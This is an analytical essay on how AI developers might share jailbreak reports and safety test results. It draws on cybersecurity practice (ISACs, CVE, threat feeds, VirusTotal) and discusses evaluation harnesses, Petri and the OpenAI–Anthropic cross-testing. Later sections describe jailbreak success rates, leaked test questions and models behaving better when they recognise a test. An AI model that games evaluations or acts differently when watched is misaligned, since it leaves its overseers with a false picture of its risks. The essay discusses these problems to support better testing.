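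The benefit also depends on the private filters missing different attacks. If all five missed the same half of the attacks that reached them, the chance of a total failure would be 2.5% instead of 0.16%. Companies can check for shared misses without showing one another their classifiers. Each could run the same 2,000 test attacks and tell a trusted coordinator which ones got through. If two filters each missed 200 attacks, they would share about 20 misses if their errors were independent. If they shared 65, as the earlier example with hard attacks would predict, at least one company should change its training data or its method. The coordinator would have to guard the results closely, because an attacker could use a list of attacks that several companies miss.

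## What cybersecurity information sharing achieved

American banks, power companies and telephone companies have trusted coordinators with sensitive security findings since around the turn of the century. Like AI developers, they often compete with one another, face the same attackers and worry that sharing information could get them sued. Their experience includes a dedicated law, common formats, a federal exchange and several official audits. The clearest successes have come from sharing details of a particular attack. Automatically exchanging millions of warnings has achieved much less relative to its cost.

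### Sharing centres

An information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, collects reports of attacks from organisations in one sector and passes them on to the others. President Clinton called for such a centre in a 1998 directive, and American financial companies set up theirs, FS-ISAC, the following year. If criminals lure a bank's staff to a fake login page, the bank can send the page's address to FS-ISAC and ask it to withhold the bank's name. Other members can then block the address and search their records for anyone who has already visited it.

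Reports usually carry a colour under the Traffic Light Protocol. Red means only the recipients may see the report. Amber lets them pass it to colleagues and clients who need it, green lets them share it within their wider community, and clear lets them publish it. Members promise to follow these rules, but no technical control enforces them, so the scheme works only among members who trust one another.

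There is little public evidence of how many attacks these centres prevent. For *A different cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who bought commercial threat reports, nine of whom also used reports from sharing communities. The head of one oil and gas company's threat team said it often heard about threats sooner from other companies in its sector than from its paid suppliers. This is one person's account, but it suggests that free sharing among competitors can sometimes warn companies sooner than an expensive commercial service.

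### The 2014 statement and the 2015 Act

Many companies' lawyers had advised them that sharing threat information with competitors might break antitrust law. In April 2014, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission issued a joint statement to reassure them. As Just Security recounts, the agencies said antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing genuine security information, because technical details of an attack are very different from prices or business plans, which competitors could use to collude.

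The statement described only how two federal agencies would enforce the law, so a private company or a state could still sue. Congress went further in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (the 2015 Act), which covers two kinds of information. "Cyber threat indicators" describe an attack or a weakness, such as the address of a server that sends malicious software. "Defensive measures" are ways of detecting or stopping an attack, such as a firewall rule.

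Sharing under the Act is voluntary. The table combines the main protections described in Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* and Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*.

| What a company might fear | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| A claim that competitors are colluding | An antitrust exemption for sharing and assistance with a cybersecurity purpose |
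| A lawsuit over the sharing itself | Limits on liability for companies that follow the Act's rules |
| A journalist or rival obtaining the report from the government | An exemption from freedom-of-information requests |
| A regulator using the report against the company that sent it | Limits on regulatory use |
| Losing the confidentiality of legal advice | Sharing does not waive legal privilege |

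In return, companies must remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. The Act also states that it does not permit price-fixing or dividing up a market.

Congress gave the Act a ten-year term, which ended on 30 September 2025. According to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), the Act lapsed for six weeks during a government shutdown, then again for a few days at the end of January 2026. Congress has since renewed it for months at a time, and the latest extension runs to 11 December 2026 (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants any long renewal to limit the government's contacts with social media companies.

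The lapses offer a rough test of how much companies depend on legal protection. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat reports, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Established members already had contracts, habits and personal contacts, and they could reasonably expect Congress to restore the Act. AI developers are closer to the newcomers' position, so legal certainty may matter more to them than it did to the Alliance's members in 2025.

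Official reviewers have generally judged the Act a success. *Cybersecurity* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concludes that the Act "positively contributed" to sharing between the government and others. But that judgement is based mainly on whether agencies wrote the required procedures, protected personal information and built sharing tools. The report doesn't estimate how many attacks the sharing stopped.

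Supporters also point to the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telecommunications networks. A law firm's article, Mondaq's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September But Then What*, credits the Act with enabling a stronger response. Companies and the FBI worked together to contain the intruders in the United States and shared what they learned with 80 other countries where the group had targeted networks. The cooperation was useful, but it is hard to know how much of it would have happened without the Act, since companies that find spies in their networks have strong reasons to call the FBI anyway.

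### STIX and TAXII

STIX is a common language for describing cyber threats, and TAXII is a common way of sending those descriptions between computers. A STIX indicator contains a pattern that software can look for. To describe a malicious server, for example, it might say

`[ipv4-addr:value = '203.0.113.5']`

which matches any connection to that internet address. The indicator must also give the time from which it is valid. It can add an expiry time, a confidence score, and links to the malware or the group behind the attack.

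A TAXII server stores these descriptions in collections. A bank's software can check the server every few minutes for anything new, then add the addresses to the bank's firewall without anyone retyping them. The bank and the sender can use different security products as long as both support the formats.

A message can follow the STIX rules and still be almost useless if it leaves out important optional fields, such as the expiry time and the explanation. Attackers often rent a server for a few days and then abandon it, and the hosting company may rent the same address to a florist the next week. If the indicator has neither field, the bank's firewall may go on blocking the florist, and an analyst who investigates cannot tell why.

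A common format doesn't guarantee that products will support it. STIX and TAXII have had several versions, and ten years after the federal government adopted them, officials still complained that security vendors supported the latest versions inconsistently. Smaller organisations could email others a description of an attack but often lacked the staff to convert it into STIX. An AI company with two safety engineers would probably have the same trouble unless its existing tools produced the common format automatically.

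### Automated Indicator Sharing

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs the largest official test of this approach. Its free Automated Indicator Sharing programme, launched in 2016, uses STIX and TAXII to share threat information in near real time among federal agencies, companies, sharing centres and foreign partners. The table uses CISA's figures from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

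| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation has fallen by almost two-thirds since 2020, and volume has fluctuated sharply because it depends on one or two contributors. It collapsed in 2022 when a federal agency that had supplied about nine million entries stopped sharing. The Record reported that the agency had unspecified security concerns. Volume recovered in 2024 almost entirely because of one cybersecurity platform, which joined that March and supplied 89% of the entries in the public collection and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5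 million entries.

Even that total may count many of the same warnings twice, because it adds the public and federal collections together and the new contributor put more than four million entries in each. In an earlier audit, *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), DHS OIG could not confirm the figures for 2019 and 2020. CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases, and they gave the auditors two diagrams showing the data flowing in different directions.

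Eight organisations interviewed for the 2022 audit generally said that the warnings were not consistently useful. Most indicators came with too little context to act on. Some flagged harmless addresses and files, and others came from participants who had not confirmed that the malware was real. The system left out some fields that could have provided context and made others optional.

CISA responded in March 2022 with a new version that had more fields for context and an "opinion score", which estimates how far other evidence supports an indicator. Participants can set their software to ignore indicators with low scores. The private participants that DHS OIG interviewed and surveyed for its 2025 audit found the programme useful. This is weak evidence of improvement, because only 10 of the 135 participants contacted replied, none of them federal agencies, and organisations that had lost interest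 in the programme would have been less likely to reply.

The programme costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. That is within the range Bouwman and colleagues found leading commercial suppliers charge. The comparison is a little unfair to the government, because many more organisations receive its warnings indirectly, through sharing centres or commercial products. Neither audit reports how many attacks the programme stopped, so nobody can say whether the money was well spent.

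In 2023, CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators with a small number of infrastructure companies through a related service. It then stopped because it decided that the results did not justify the staff and technology costs of handling classified material.

Targeted sharing has a better record. According to the 2022 audit, organisations shared details of the malware from the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in a widely used program's updates. CISA and a US military cyber team used those details to analyse variants of the malware and trace their origins. As with Salt Typhoon, the recipients were looking for signs of a known campaign, so they knew what each indicator meant and why it mattered.

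### What it means when threat feeds don't match

A threat feed is a continually updated list of indicators. A company can get one free from a public source, through a sharing community or from a commercial supplier. Researchers have repeatedly found that suppliers following the same criminals produce dissimilar lists.

Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea leaves*, developed a set of measures for comparing public and commercial feeds. Besides a feed's size, speed, accuracy and coverage, they measured how much it adds to other feeds. The "differential contribution" of feed $A$ over feed $B$ is

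$$\frac{|A\setminus B|}{|A|}$$

which is the share of $A$'s entries that $B$ lacks. If $A$ has 1,000 entries and 40 of them are also in $B$, the result is 0.96. The "exclusive contribution" is the share of entries that appear in none of the other feeds. They concluded that existing feeds had significant limitations for the job of defending networks. Bouwman and colleagues, summarising this and other work on mostly free feeds, report that the overlap between two feeds is often very small and never more than 10%.

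Those studies did not establish whether expensive feeds were better. Suppliers charge $100,000 to $650,000 a year and usually forbid customers to show the feeds to outsiders. Bouwman and colleagues gained access when one of them became an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two market leaders. They examined about 420,000 indicators from 2013 to 2018, covering internet addresses, domains and hashes of malicious files.

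For a fair comparison, the researchers looked at 22 groups of attackers that both suppliers said they tracked. They also chose settings that tend to exaggerate overlap, such as treating an indicator as valid for 360 days when earlier work had used 30. Even so, on average only 2.8% of a group's internet addresses, 4.0% of its domains and 2.5% of its file hashes appeared in both suppliers' data. The highest overlap for any group was 21%, for internet addresses. When both suppliers listed the same indicator, one typically listed it more than a month after the other, although this comparison used only 44 indicators.

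Researchers have responded to the low overlap between threat feeds with different advice. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) recommends using as many sources as possible, because each covers threats that the others don't. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) warns that adding feeds can overwhelm a security team with false alarms. Both can be right, because two very different situations can produce the same overlap.

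Take two feeds with 1,000 entries each, 40 of which are in both. If every entry is a genuine threat and each feed is an independent sample of all threats, the total number of threats is about

$$\frac{1{,}000\times1{,}000}{40}=25{,}000$$

Each feed then covers only 4% of them. But the overlap would also be 40 if there were just 50 genuine threats, each feed had found 45 of them, and the rest of both lists were false positives.

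| | Every entry is genuine | Most entries are false |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine threats in total | 25,000 | 50 |
| Genuine threats on each list | 1,000 | 45 |
| Genuine threats on the combined list | 1,960 | 50 |
| False entries on the combined list | 0 | 1,910 |

In the first case, a company that adds the second feed nearly doubles the number of threats it can detect. In the second, it can detect five more threats but also receives 955 more false entries. Someone has to check a sample of the entries to tell these cases apart, because comparing the lists isn't enough.

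*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) found that public reports from leading security companies added 29.6 percentage points of coverage to other sources. It also cited the low overlap between two paid feeds as a sign that buying such feeds would add little more. But overlap would also be low if each paid feed contained thousands of genuine threats that nobody else had found, so low overlap alone doesn't support that conclusion.

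High overlap between feeds can also mislead. Bouwman and colleagues deliberately included free feeds that others often copied, and 83% of one feed's entries also appeared in another. A company that saw the same address in both might think two investigators had confirmed it, when one feed had copied the other.

Bouwman and Le Pochat, in *Helping hands*, provide some of the best evidence that pooling information can find new threats. They studied a large volunteer community that shared warnings about online attacks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing defences already listed 58.4% of the domains on the community's blocklist when the volunteers added them. For domains related to COVID-19, the figure was only 25.1%, so about three-quarters were new to those defences. The volunteers contributed most when they focused on a new threat that established services did not yet cover well.

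The customers Bouwman and colleagues interviewed cared surprisingly little about missed threats. They preferred small, carefully chosen feeds because their analysts had limited time, even though a smaller feed may miss more. AI safety teams are likely to make the same choice. If an exchange sends them 500 unexplained jailbreaks a week, they may stop reading before an important one arrives.

### A common name for each flaw

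Cybersecurity has done better at naming software flaws than at listing attackers' addresses. Before 1999, each maker of security scanners had its own names for flaws, so a customer with two scanners could not easily tell whether both had found the same flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known flaw a number, such as CVE-2021-44228 for Log4Shell. Scanners, news reports and the software maker's repair notice can all use that number, so a company can search its systems for the flaw without guessing which names refer to it.

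Without such a list for groups of attackers, one supplier may call a group Deep Panda while another calls it APT19. Bouwman and colleagues could match only about 30% of two suppliers' indicators to groups on a public list of aliases, although the suppliers had attached a group to 60% of them.

Hundreds of software companies and other organisations can assign CVE numbers to flaws, but the CVE list has depended on one funder, the US government, which contracts MITRE, an American non-profit, to run it. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that the contract would expire the next day. If the list had stopped, security products would have kept working, but their makers would soon have had no agreed way to refer to new flaws. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment.

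The scare led to several attempts to reduce this dependence. Members of the CVE board announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to give the list a wider base of support. A Luxembourg computer security centre launched GCVE, which lets many organisations issue numbers without going through a central body. The EU also opened its own vulnerability database, which it had already been planning.

These projects fix different problems. More funders would make the existing list safer, while additional lists would provide a replacement if one failed. But additional lists could also bring back the confusion of the 1990s if they gave the same flaw unrelated numbers. GCVE reduces that risk by including existing CVE numbers in its own system. AI developers that agree on a way to name jailbreaks could take similar precautions from the start by letting several organisations assign names under one set of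 rules and keeping full copies of the list in more than one place.

Dependence on one government also affects what people know about each flaw. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds details to CVE entries, such as how serious a flaw is and which products have it. Daniel told Roll Call that because of staff and budget cuts, NIST now does this for only some flaws and CISA sends out fewer alerts. A name without these details is still useful for matching records, but a small company may not have anyone who can work them out.

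### VirusTotal's contribution rule

VirusTotal, which Google owns, lets anyone upload a suspicious file and see whether dozens of antivirus programs flag it as malicious. Security companies can also pay for automatic access to the results. By 2016, some newer companies were using their competitors' results to improve their own products without letting VirusTotal run their scanners in return. They were using malware detection that older companies had paid for to win those companies' customers.

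In May 2016, VirusTotal changed its terms to require any company that wanted antivirus results through the automatic service to add its own scanner to the public site. New scanners also needed a certificate or favourable reviews from independent testers. Some companies lost access, but several newer ones later joined, including CrowdStrike, which added its scanner that August.

VirusTotal's rule worked partly because contributions were easy to see. Everyone could check whether a scanner had returned a verdict on a file and compare that verdict with the others. Rules that count discoveries, by contrast, can penalise a company that searched hard but was unlucky. The threat of exclusion was also serious, because VirusTotal had something valuable to withhold.

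AI developers could apply the same design to safety classifiers. A coordinator could continually send new suspicious prompts to every member, and each member would have to return its classifier's verdicts to see everyone else's. Members would learn which attacks they had missed without handing over their classifiers.

Companies that can see one another's verdicts may be tempted to copy them. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky tested this around 2010. It created 20 harmless files, deliberately labelled ten of them as malicious, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Within ten days, as many as 14 other companies were flagging the ten mislabelled files, but not the other ten. AI companies that trained their classifiers on one another's verdicts could spread mistakes in the same way, and would lose some of the independence that makes their verdicts worth comparing. Requiring members to submit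 their own verdicts before seeing anyone else's could reduce the problem.

### Software flaws and model failures

A CVE entry can usually name the faulty software and the affected versions. The Log4Shell flaw, for example, was in the logging program Log4j. Administrators could check whether a computer had an affected version, and Log4j's developers could find and change the faulty code. Failures of AI models are often less definite. The same jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next, because models usually generate text partly at random.

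This makes it harder for a company to know whether a warning applies to its own model. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time and the company tries it ten times, the chance that it never works is

$$0.95^{10}\approx60\%$$

so the company will more often than not conclude wrongly that its model is safe. It needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A useful warning should therefore say how many times the sender tried the jailbreak and how often it worked, as well as which model and settings the sender used.

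Repairs are also a matter of degree. A company might train its model until a jailbreak's success rate falls from 40% to 2%, but someone who tries it 50 times still has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. The attacker may also find a new wording that works better. Reports about AI failures therefore need to record how much a fix helped, whereas a software vulnerability record can often just list the first safe version.

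Jailbreaks are also hard to name, because two may use different words but work for the same reason, and nobody may understand that reason well enough to explain it. Giving every wording its own number would soon fill the list with near-duplicates, but if a number covered a whole technique, such as hiding a request inside a fictional story, a company could not claim to have fixed it. Developers may need a name for each technique and a separate record for each tested prompt, much as cybersecurity uses one list for types of attack and another for individual flaws.

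AI developers have two advantages, however. The first is that they can fix flaws faster. After Log4Shell, thousands of organisations had to find and update their own copies of Log4j, and some took months. OpenAI or Anthropic can update a model or classifier on its own servers and protect every user of that service at once. Developers of open models can't do this, because people may keep using the old weights.

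The second advantage is that a company can test a shared jailbreak on its own model, whereas a bank that receives a suspicious internet address often cannot find out what is behind it. AI companies could report whether each jailbreak worked and whether they then fixed the weakness. An exchange that collected these reports could measure its own usefulness, which Automated Indicator Sharing has never managed to do, and could drop the kinds of warning that nobody acts on.

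The legal protections for sharing cybersecurity information only partly carry over to AI. Daniel thinks the 2015 Act's definitions could arguably cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he wants Congress to add terms for new threats such as distillation. Just Security argues that the Act does not cover the current set of AI risks, which is why some lawmakers have proposed a similar law for AI. A jailbreak that helps someone break into a bank's computers is fairly close to the threats Congress had in mind in 2015, but one that helps someone make a biological weapon is not, because the victim is not a computer system.

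### The planned AI sharing centre

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. It would share information about AI-related security threats across critical infrastructure, such as banks, hospitals and power companies. Madhavi Singh, writing about antitrust in 2026 when the centre was still a plan, hopes that a supervised exchange would save AI companies from having to form their own private groups.

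The AI-ISAC would serve a different purpose from the Frontier Model Forum, whose exchange connects only a few large developers. A hospital can see what an AI-assisted attack did to its computers, but usually not which model or account the attacker used. The developer may have records of the account and the conversation but not know that the attack succeeded. A centre that combined their information could help the developer find the account while its owner was still planning other attacks.

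Companies would be more willing to join if their reports didn't automatically become evidence for regulators. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if taking part can trigger legal reporting duties. The 2015 Act dealt with a similar fear by limiting how regulators could use shared information, and the AI-ISAC would need comparable rules. A company that caused a serious accident should still have to report it, but through a separate channel.

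One advantage of choosing Homeland Security is that it has ten years of experience with Automated Indicator Sharing, and its own auditors have documented what went wrong. But CISA, the part of the department with that experience, has faced repeated attempts to cut its budget. If the government paid for the whole centre, a budget dispute could shut it down, as one nearly did to the CVE list. Large AI developers could pay most of the costs instead, with free membership for hospitals and start-ups, as long as paying members didn't decide whose warnings the centre passed on.

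## Whether evaluations need a common harness

An AI company warned about a jailbreak can test the jailbreak on its own model, but the result will depend partly on the harness it uses. The scores that regulators and customers use to compare companies' models also depend partly on the harness. Developers could all run their tests on one common harness, but researchers disagree about how much difference that would make, and the best harness for comparing models may be a poor one for estimating how dangerous they are.

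### What a harness fixes

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an AI agent can break into a practice server. The harness sets the tools, the wording of the instructions, the time and token limits, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. It also determines what to cut if the session grows too long for the model to take in at once. A model that breaks in on 30% of attempts will score 30% with one attempt, but 66% with three if any success counts. The scoring rule may or may not give partial credit for finding a password along the way.

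Some of this software can be part of the product as well as the test. Customers of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, use a Claude model together with the instructions and tools around it. Researchers often call this surrounding software a scaffold. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, said in October 2026 that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

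### The same model with different scores

SWE-bench Pro tests whether an agent can solve problems in real software projects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares six leading models that all used the same harness, SEAL. They scored between 41.0% and 45.9%, with Claude Opus 4.5 at the top. In Claude Code, its developer's own harness, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 55.4%. Changing the harness raised its score by 9.5 percentage points, almost twice the gap between the first and sixth models. If the sixth model gained as much from its own developer's harness, it would score 50.5% and appear to beat every model still using SEAL.

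The table shows some of the other cases they collected.

| Test | Model | Lower score | Higher score | Change of harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | 58.6% | 72–75% | SWE-agent to the developer's own |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 68% | A general-purpose harness to SWE-agent |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5 (medium effort) | 12% | 46% | A general-purpose harness to SWE-agent |
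| Terminal-Bench 2 | GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 69.7% | 77.0% | Automated improvements to the harness |

A collection of striking cases can make harness effects look larger than they usually are. Some of the differences may also come from a poor adapter, the code that connects the harness to the test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) describes a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Using more input tokens doesn't guarantee a better score. On another test, a model scored 57.8% under one harness and 52.1% under a second that used 65 times as many.

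Chance can produce large differences in scores when a test is short. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o completed four fewer of 15 customer-service tasks when a single setting was changed. But a Claude Sonnet model completed two more tasks when it was run again with nothing changed.

Other tests have found small harness effects. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which asks agents to organise scattered information, found that each harness raised or lowered scores by less than one point on average, while the models' average scores spanned 27.2 points. The largest difference for any one model was 5.3 points. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the same harness.

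Zhang and colleagues make their claim only about long tasks and models of similar ability. They divide the variation in scores into three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score})=V_{\text{model}}+V_{\text{harness}}+V_{\text{interaction}}$$

The interaction is the part that arises because a harness helps some models more than others. For example, suppose two models get these scores under two harnesses:

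| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 62 |
| Model B | 50 | 70 |

The models average 61 and 60, so the choice of model contributes only 0.25 to the total variance of 50.75. The choice of harness contributes 30.25, and the interaction between model and harness contributes 20.25. A tester using only harness 1 would put model A ahead by 10 points, while one using only harness 2 would put model B ahead by 8.

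How consistently different harnesses rank the same models depends on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured this consistency on a scale where 1 is perfect. The result was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results, but only 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, which asks them to use websites. The second estimate is very uncertain, and the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.58. Even so, a regulator shouldn't assume that a ranking from one harness would hold under another without checking that test.

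### A score for comparison and a score for risk

If a rule required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50% on a test like SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 would need them when tested in Claude Code but not when tested under SEAL. The common harness would be fairer for ranking the six models, but an attacker can use whichever harness works best. A safety test that uses a weak common harness can therefore make every model look less dangerous than it is.

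A common harness can also suit some models better than others. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared ten models under seven harnesses. In all 20 repetitions of the analysis, choosing the best harness for each model gave better results on new tasks than choosing one for all ten. If the companies planning the Standards Authority chose a harness that suited their own models, a rival's model could fail a test it would have passed with a different harness.

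One solution is to report two scores, one from the common harness and one from the strongest harness the tester can find. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* goes further and recommends testing models under several harnesses, at least when the aim is to judge the model and not the whole product. This is expensive, since testing ten models on Harness-Bench's 274 tasks takes 2,740 runs with one harness and 19,180 with seven. A small developer might be able to run only the common harness, leaving a government tester or an outside evaluator to look for a stronger one.

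Zhang and colleagues don't want everyone to use the same harness. They would accept either a fixed harness for all models or an experiment that varies harnesses and models together, provided the testers disclose what they used. Disclosure takes little effort, and without it a reader can't tell whether a five-point improvement came from a better model or better tools.

### Inspect, Petri, AILuminate and Every Eval Ever

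The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free, open-source framework for writing and running evaluations, in 2024. An Inspect test has a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them, and a "scorer" that marks the results. Testers can easily measure the effect of the harness by changing the solver while keeping the tasks and scorer the same. Inspect also keeps a detailed log of each run. Developers can run other organisations' Inspect tests without rebuilding them. METR has moved its tests to Inspect.

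Two companies that both use Inspect can still get different scores for the same model, because each can choose its own instructions, tools and time limits. To make their scores comparable, they would need to agree on those settings as well as the software.

Anthropic built Petri on top of Inspect and released it as open source in October 2025. A tester gives Petri a short description of a situation, such as an AI assistant discovering fraud at the company it works for. One AI model, the auditor, then plays the people in the situation and makes up the results of any tools the tested model uses. Another model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores it for deception and other bad behaviour. The first release included 111 situations, which Anthropic had tried on 14 models.

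Because the auditor improvises, it can have quite different conversations with two models even when it starts from the same description. This lets Petri explore behaviour that a fixed list of questions would miss, but it makes small differences between scores harder to interpret. A stricter judge or a more inventive auditor can also change the result, so testers who want to compare scores need to use the same versions of the judge and auditor.

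MLCommons took nearly the opposite approach with AILuminate, which tests every chatbot with prompts from the same fixed collection. The first version has 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half hidden from developers. The benchmark compares each chatbot with a reference made up of smaller open models. If the reference gives unsafe answers to 2% of prompts, a chatbot's rate must be below 1% for a grade of "very good" and below 0.1% for "excellent". MLCommons has graded models from several large developers. But the prompts in the first version are single messages, so a good grade doesn't show how a model would behave as an agent with access to someone's email.

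These tools don't have to report results in the same form, and many published scores come from papers or leaderboards that leave out the settings. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) introduces a common format for all of these results. Each record lists who ran the test, the model, the settings and how the score was calculated. It can also include the model's answers to individual questions. The project's designers collected structured feedback from about 40 researchers and less formal feedback from about 110.

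Such a format would list Claude Opus 4.5's two SWE-bench Pro scores as results for the same model under different conditions. A reader could then see why the scores differ, though they still wouldn't be comparable. If the records also included individual answers, another researcher could apply a new scoring rule without paying to run the model again. But those answers are optional, and companies are least likely to publish them for tests on dangerous subjects.

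### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from running their own safety tests on each other's models. Each company had given the other API access and relaxed some safeguards that would have blocked the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

The companies tested different things. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* says OpenAI examined jailbreaks, false statements, scheming, and whether a model followed the right instructions when it received conflicting ones. Anthropic used many long, simulated conversations about difficult or high-stakes situations. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said companies should compare notes on such tests because no single team could explore all the useful ideas.

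In Anthropic's tests, o3 was better aligned overall than Claude Opus 4. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally resisted jailbreaks, while GPT-4.1 was more vulnerable, according to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025). OpenAI found that the Claude models followed the right instructions well but did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks. Asianet Newsable reported that turning off Claude's reasoning sometimes improved its jailbreak results, so even under one harness, a model's results could depend on whether its reasoning was on.

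The results for false statements depended heavily on the settings and scoring. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions when they were unsure. OpenAI's models answered more often but made more mistakes, especially without web browsing. Many people use these models with a browser, so the test could overstate how often those users would get a false answer.

A made-up test of 100 questions shows how much the scoring can matter. A cautious model declines 70 questions and gets 24 of the other 30 right. A bolder model answers 90 and gets 54 right.

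| Measure | Cautious model | Bolder model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 24% | 54% |
| Questions answered wrongly | 6% | 36% |
| Share of its answers that were correct | 80% | 60% |

The bolder model scores better on the first measure and worse on the other two. A hospital might prefer the cautious model, and a quiz player might prefer the bolder one.

OpenAI could compare both companies' models on its own jailbreak test, and Anthropic could do the same with its simulated conversations. But nobody could sensibly combine the two sets of results into one safety score, because the companies had tested for different things and used different scoring rules. Each company had also developed its tests while working on its own models, so it probably knew more about how to get the best or worst behaviour out of those models.

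The exercise was still useful, since each company's tests could expose problems that the other hadn't thought to look for. But it depended on goodwill between rivals. Earlier that month, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reported that Anthropic expected closely coordinated exercises to remain "a small part" of its safety testing.

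### Why common questions are riskier

Companies can share a harness without sharing the questions they put into it. Common questions make scores easier to compare, but they lose their value when models or developers learn the answers.

Even a small leak can matter. If a tenth of the SWE-bench Pro tasks had leaked into the training data of a model with a true score of 45.9%, and the model solved all of those and its usual share of the rest, it would score 51.3%. That gain is larger than the full spread of the six models' scores under SEAL. A harness can also leak answers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a report that one official harness showed models worked examples that overlapped with the test.

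Developers can also train for a test without seeing its answers. If customers choose chatbots by their AILuminate grades, a developer has reason to train on similar prompts and less reason to work on long conversations, which the test leaves out. Hidden prompts help reveal the narrowest kind of training for the test. A chatbot that does much better on the practice half than on the hidden half has probably learned the specific questions rather than how to respond safely in general.

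Models may also recognise a test and behave better than they otherwise would. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) names this "evaluation awareness" as one reason why testing a finished model isn't enough. Suppose a model would deceive users in 10% of real situations, but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of the test situations, the tester will see deception in 4% of them. If the test becomes well known and the model learns to recognise 90%, the figure will fall to 1% although the model is no more honest. Anthropic updated Petri in early 2026 to make its situations harder to recognise.

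Some evaluation questions are too dangerous to publish. A test of whether a model can help make a virus more contagious needs an answer key, and a good answer key would help an attacker. A trusted organisation can keep the key to itself, but to test a model it usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. Testers need either a reliable promise that the developer won't keep the questions or a secure computer on which they can run the model.

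A common harness avoids most of these problems because it doesn't have to contain any questions. Testers can write a new set each year, keep it hidden until every model has taken it, and then publish the harmless parts. To compare one year with the next, they can give both sets to an unchanged old model. If the old model scores 50% on last year's questions and 40% on this year's, the new set is harder, and a newer model whose score stayed at 50% has probably improved.

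### Evaluators who work inside several companies

An outside evaluator can use what it learns at one company when evaluating another, without the rivals having to trust each other. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial of this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, so that METR could assess the danger of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report, and the companies approved any non-public information in the latter.

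In October 2026, Anthropic let six METR employees work in its offices, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Its other evaluators include the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive.

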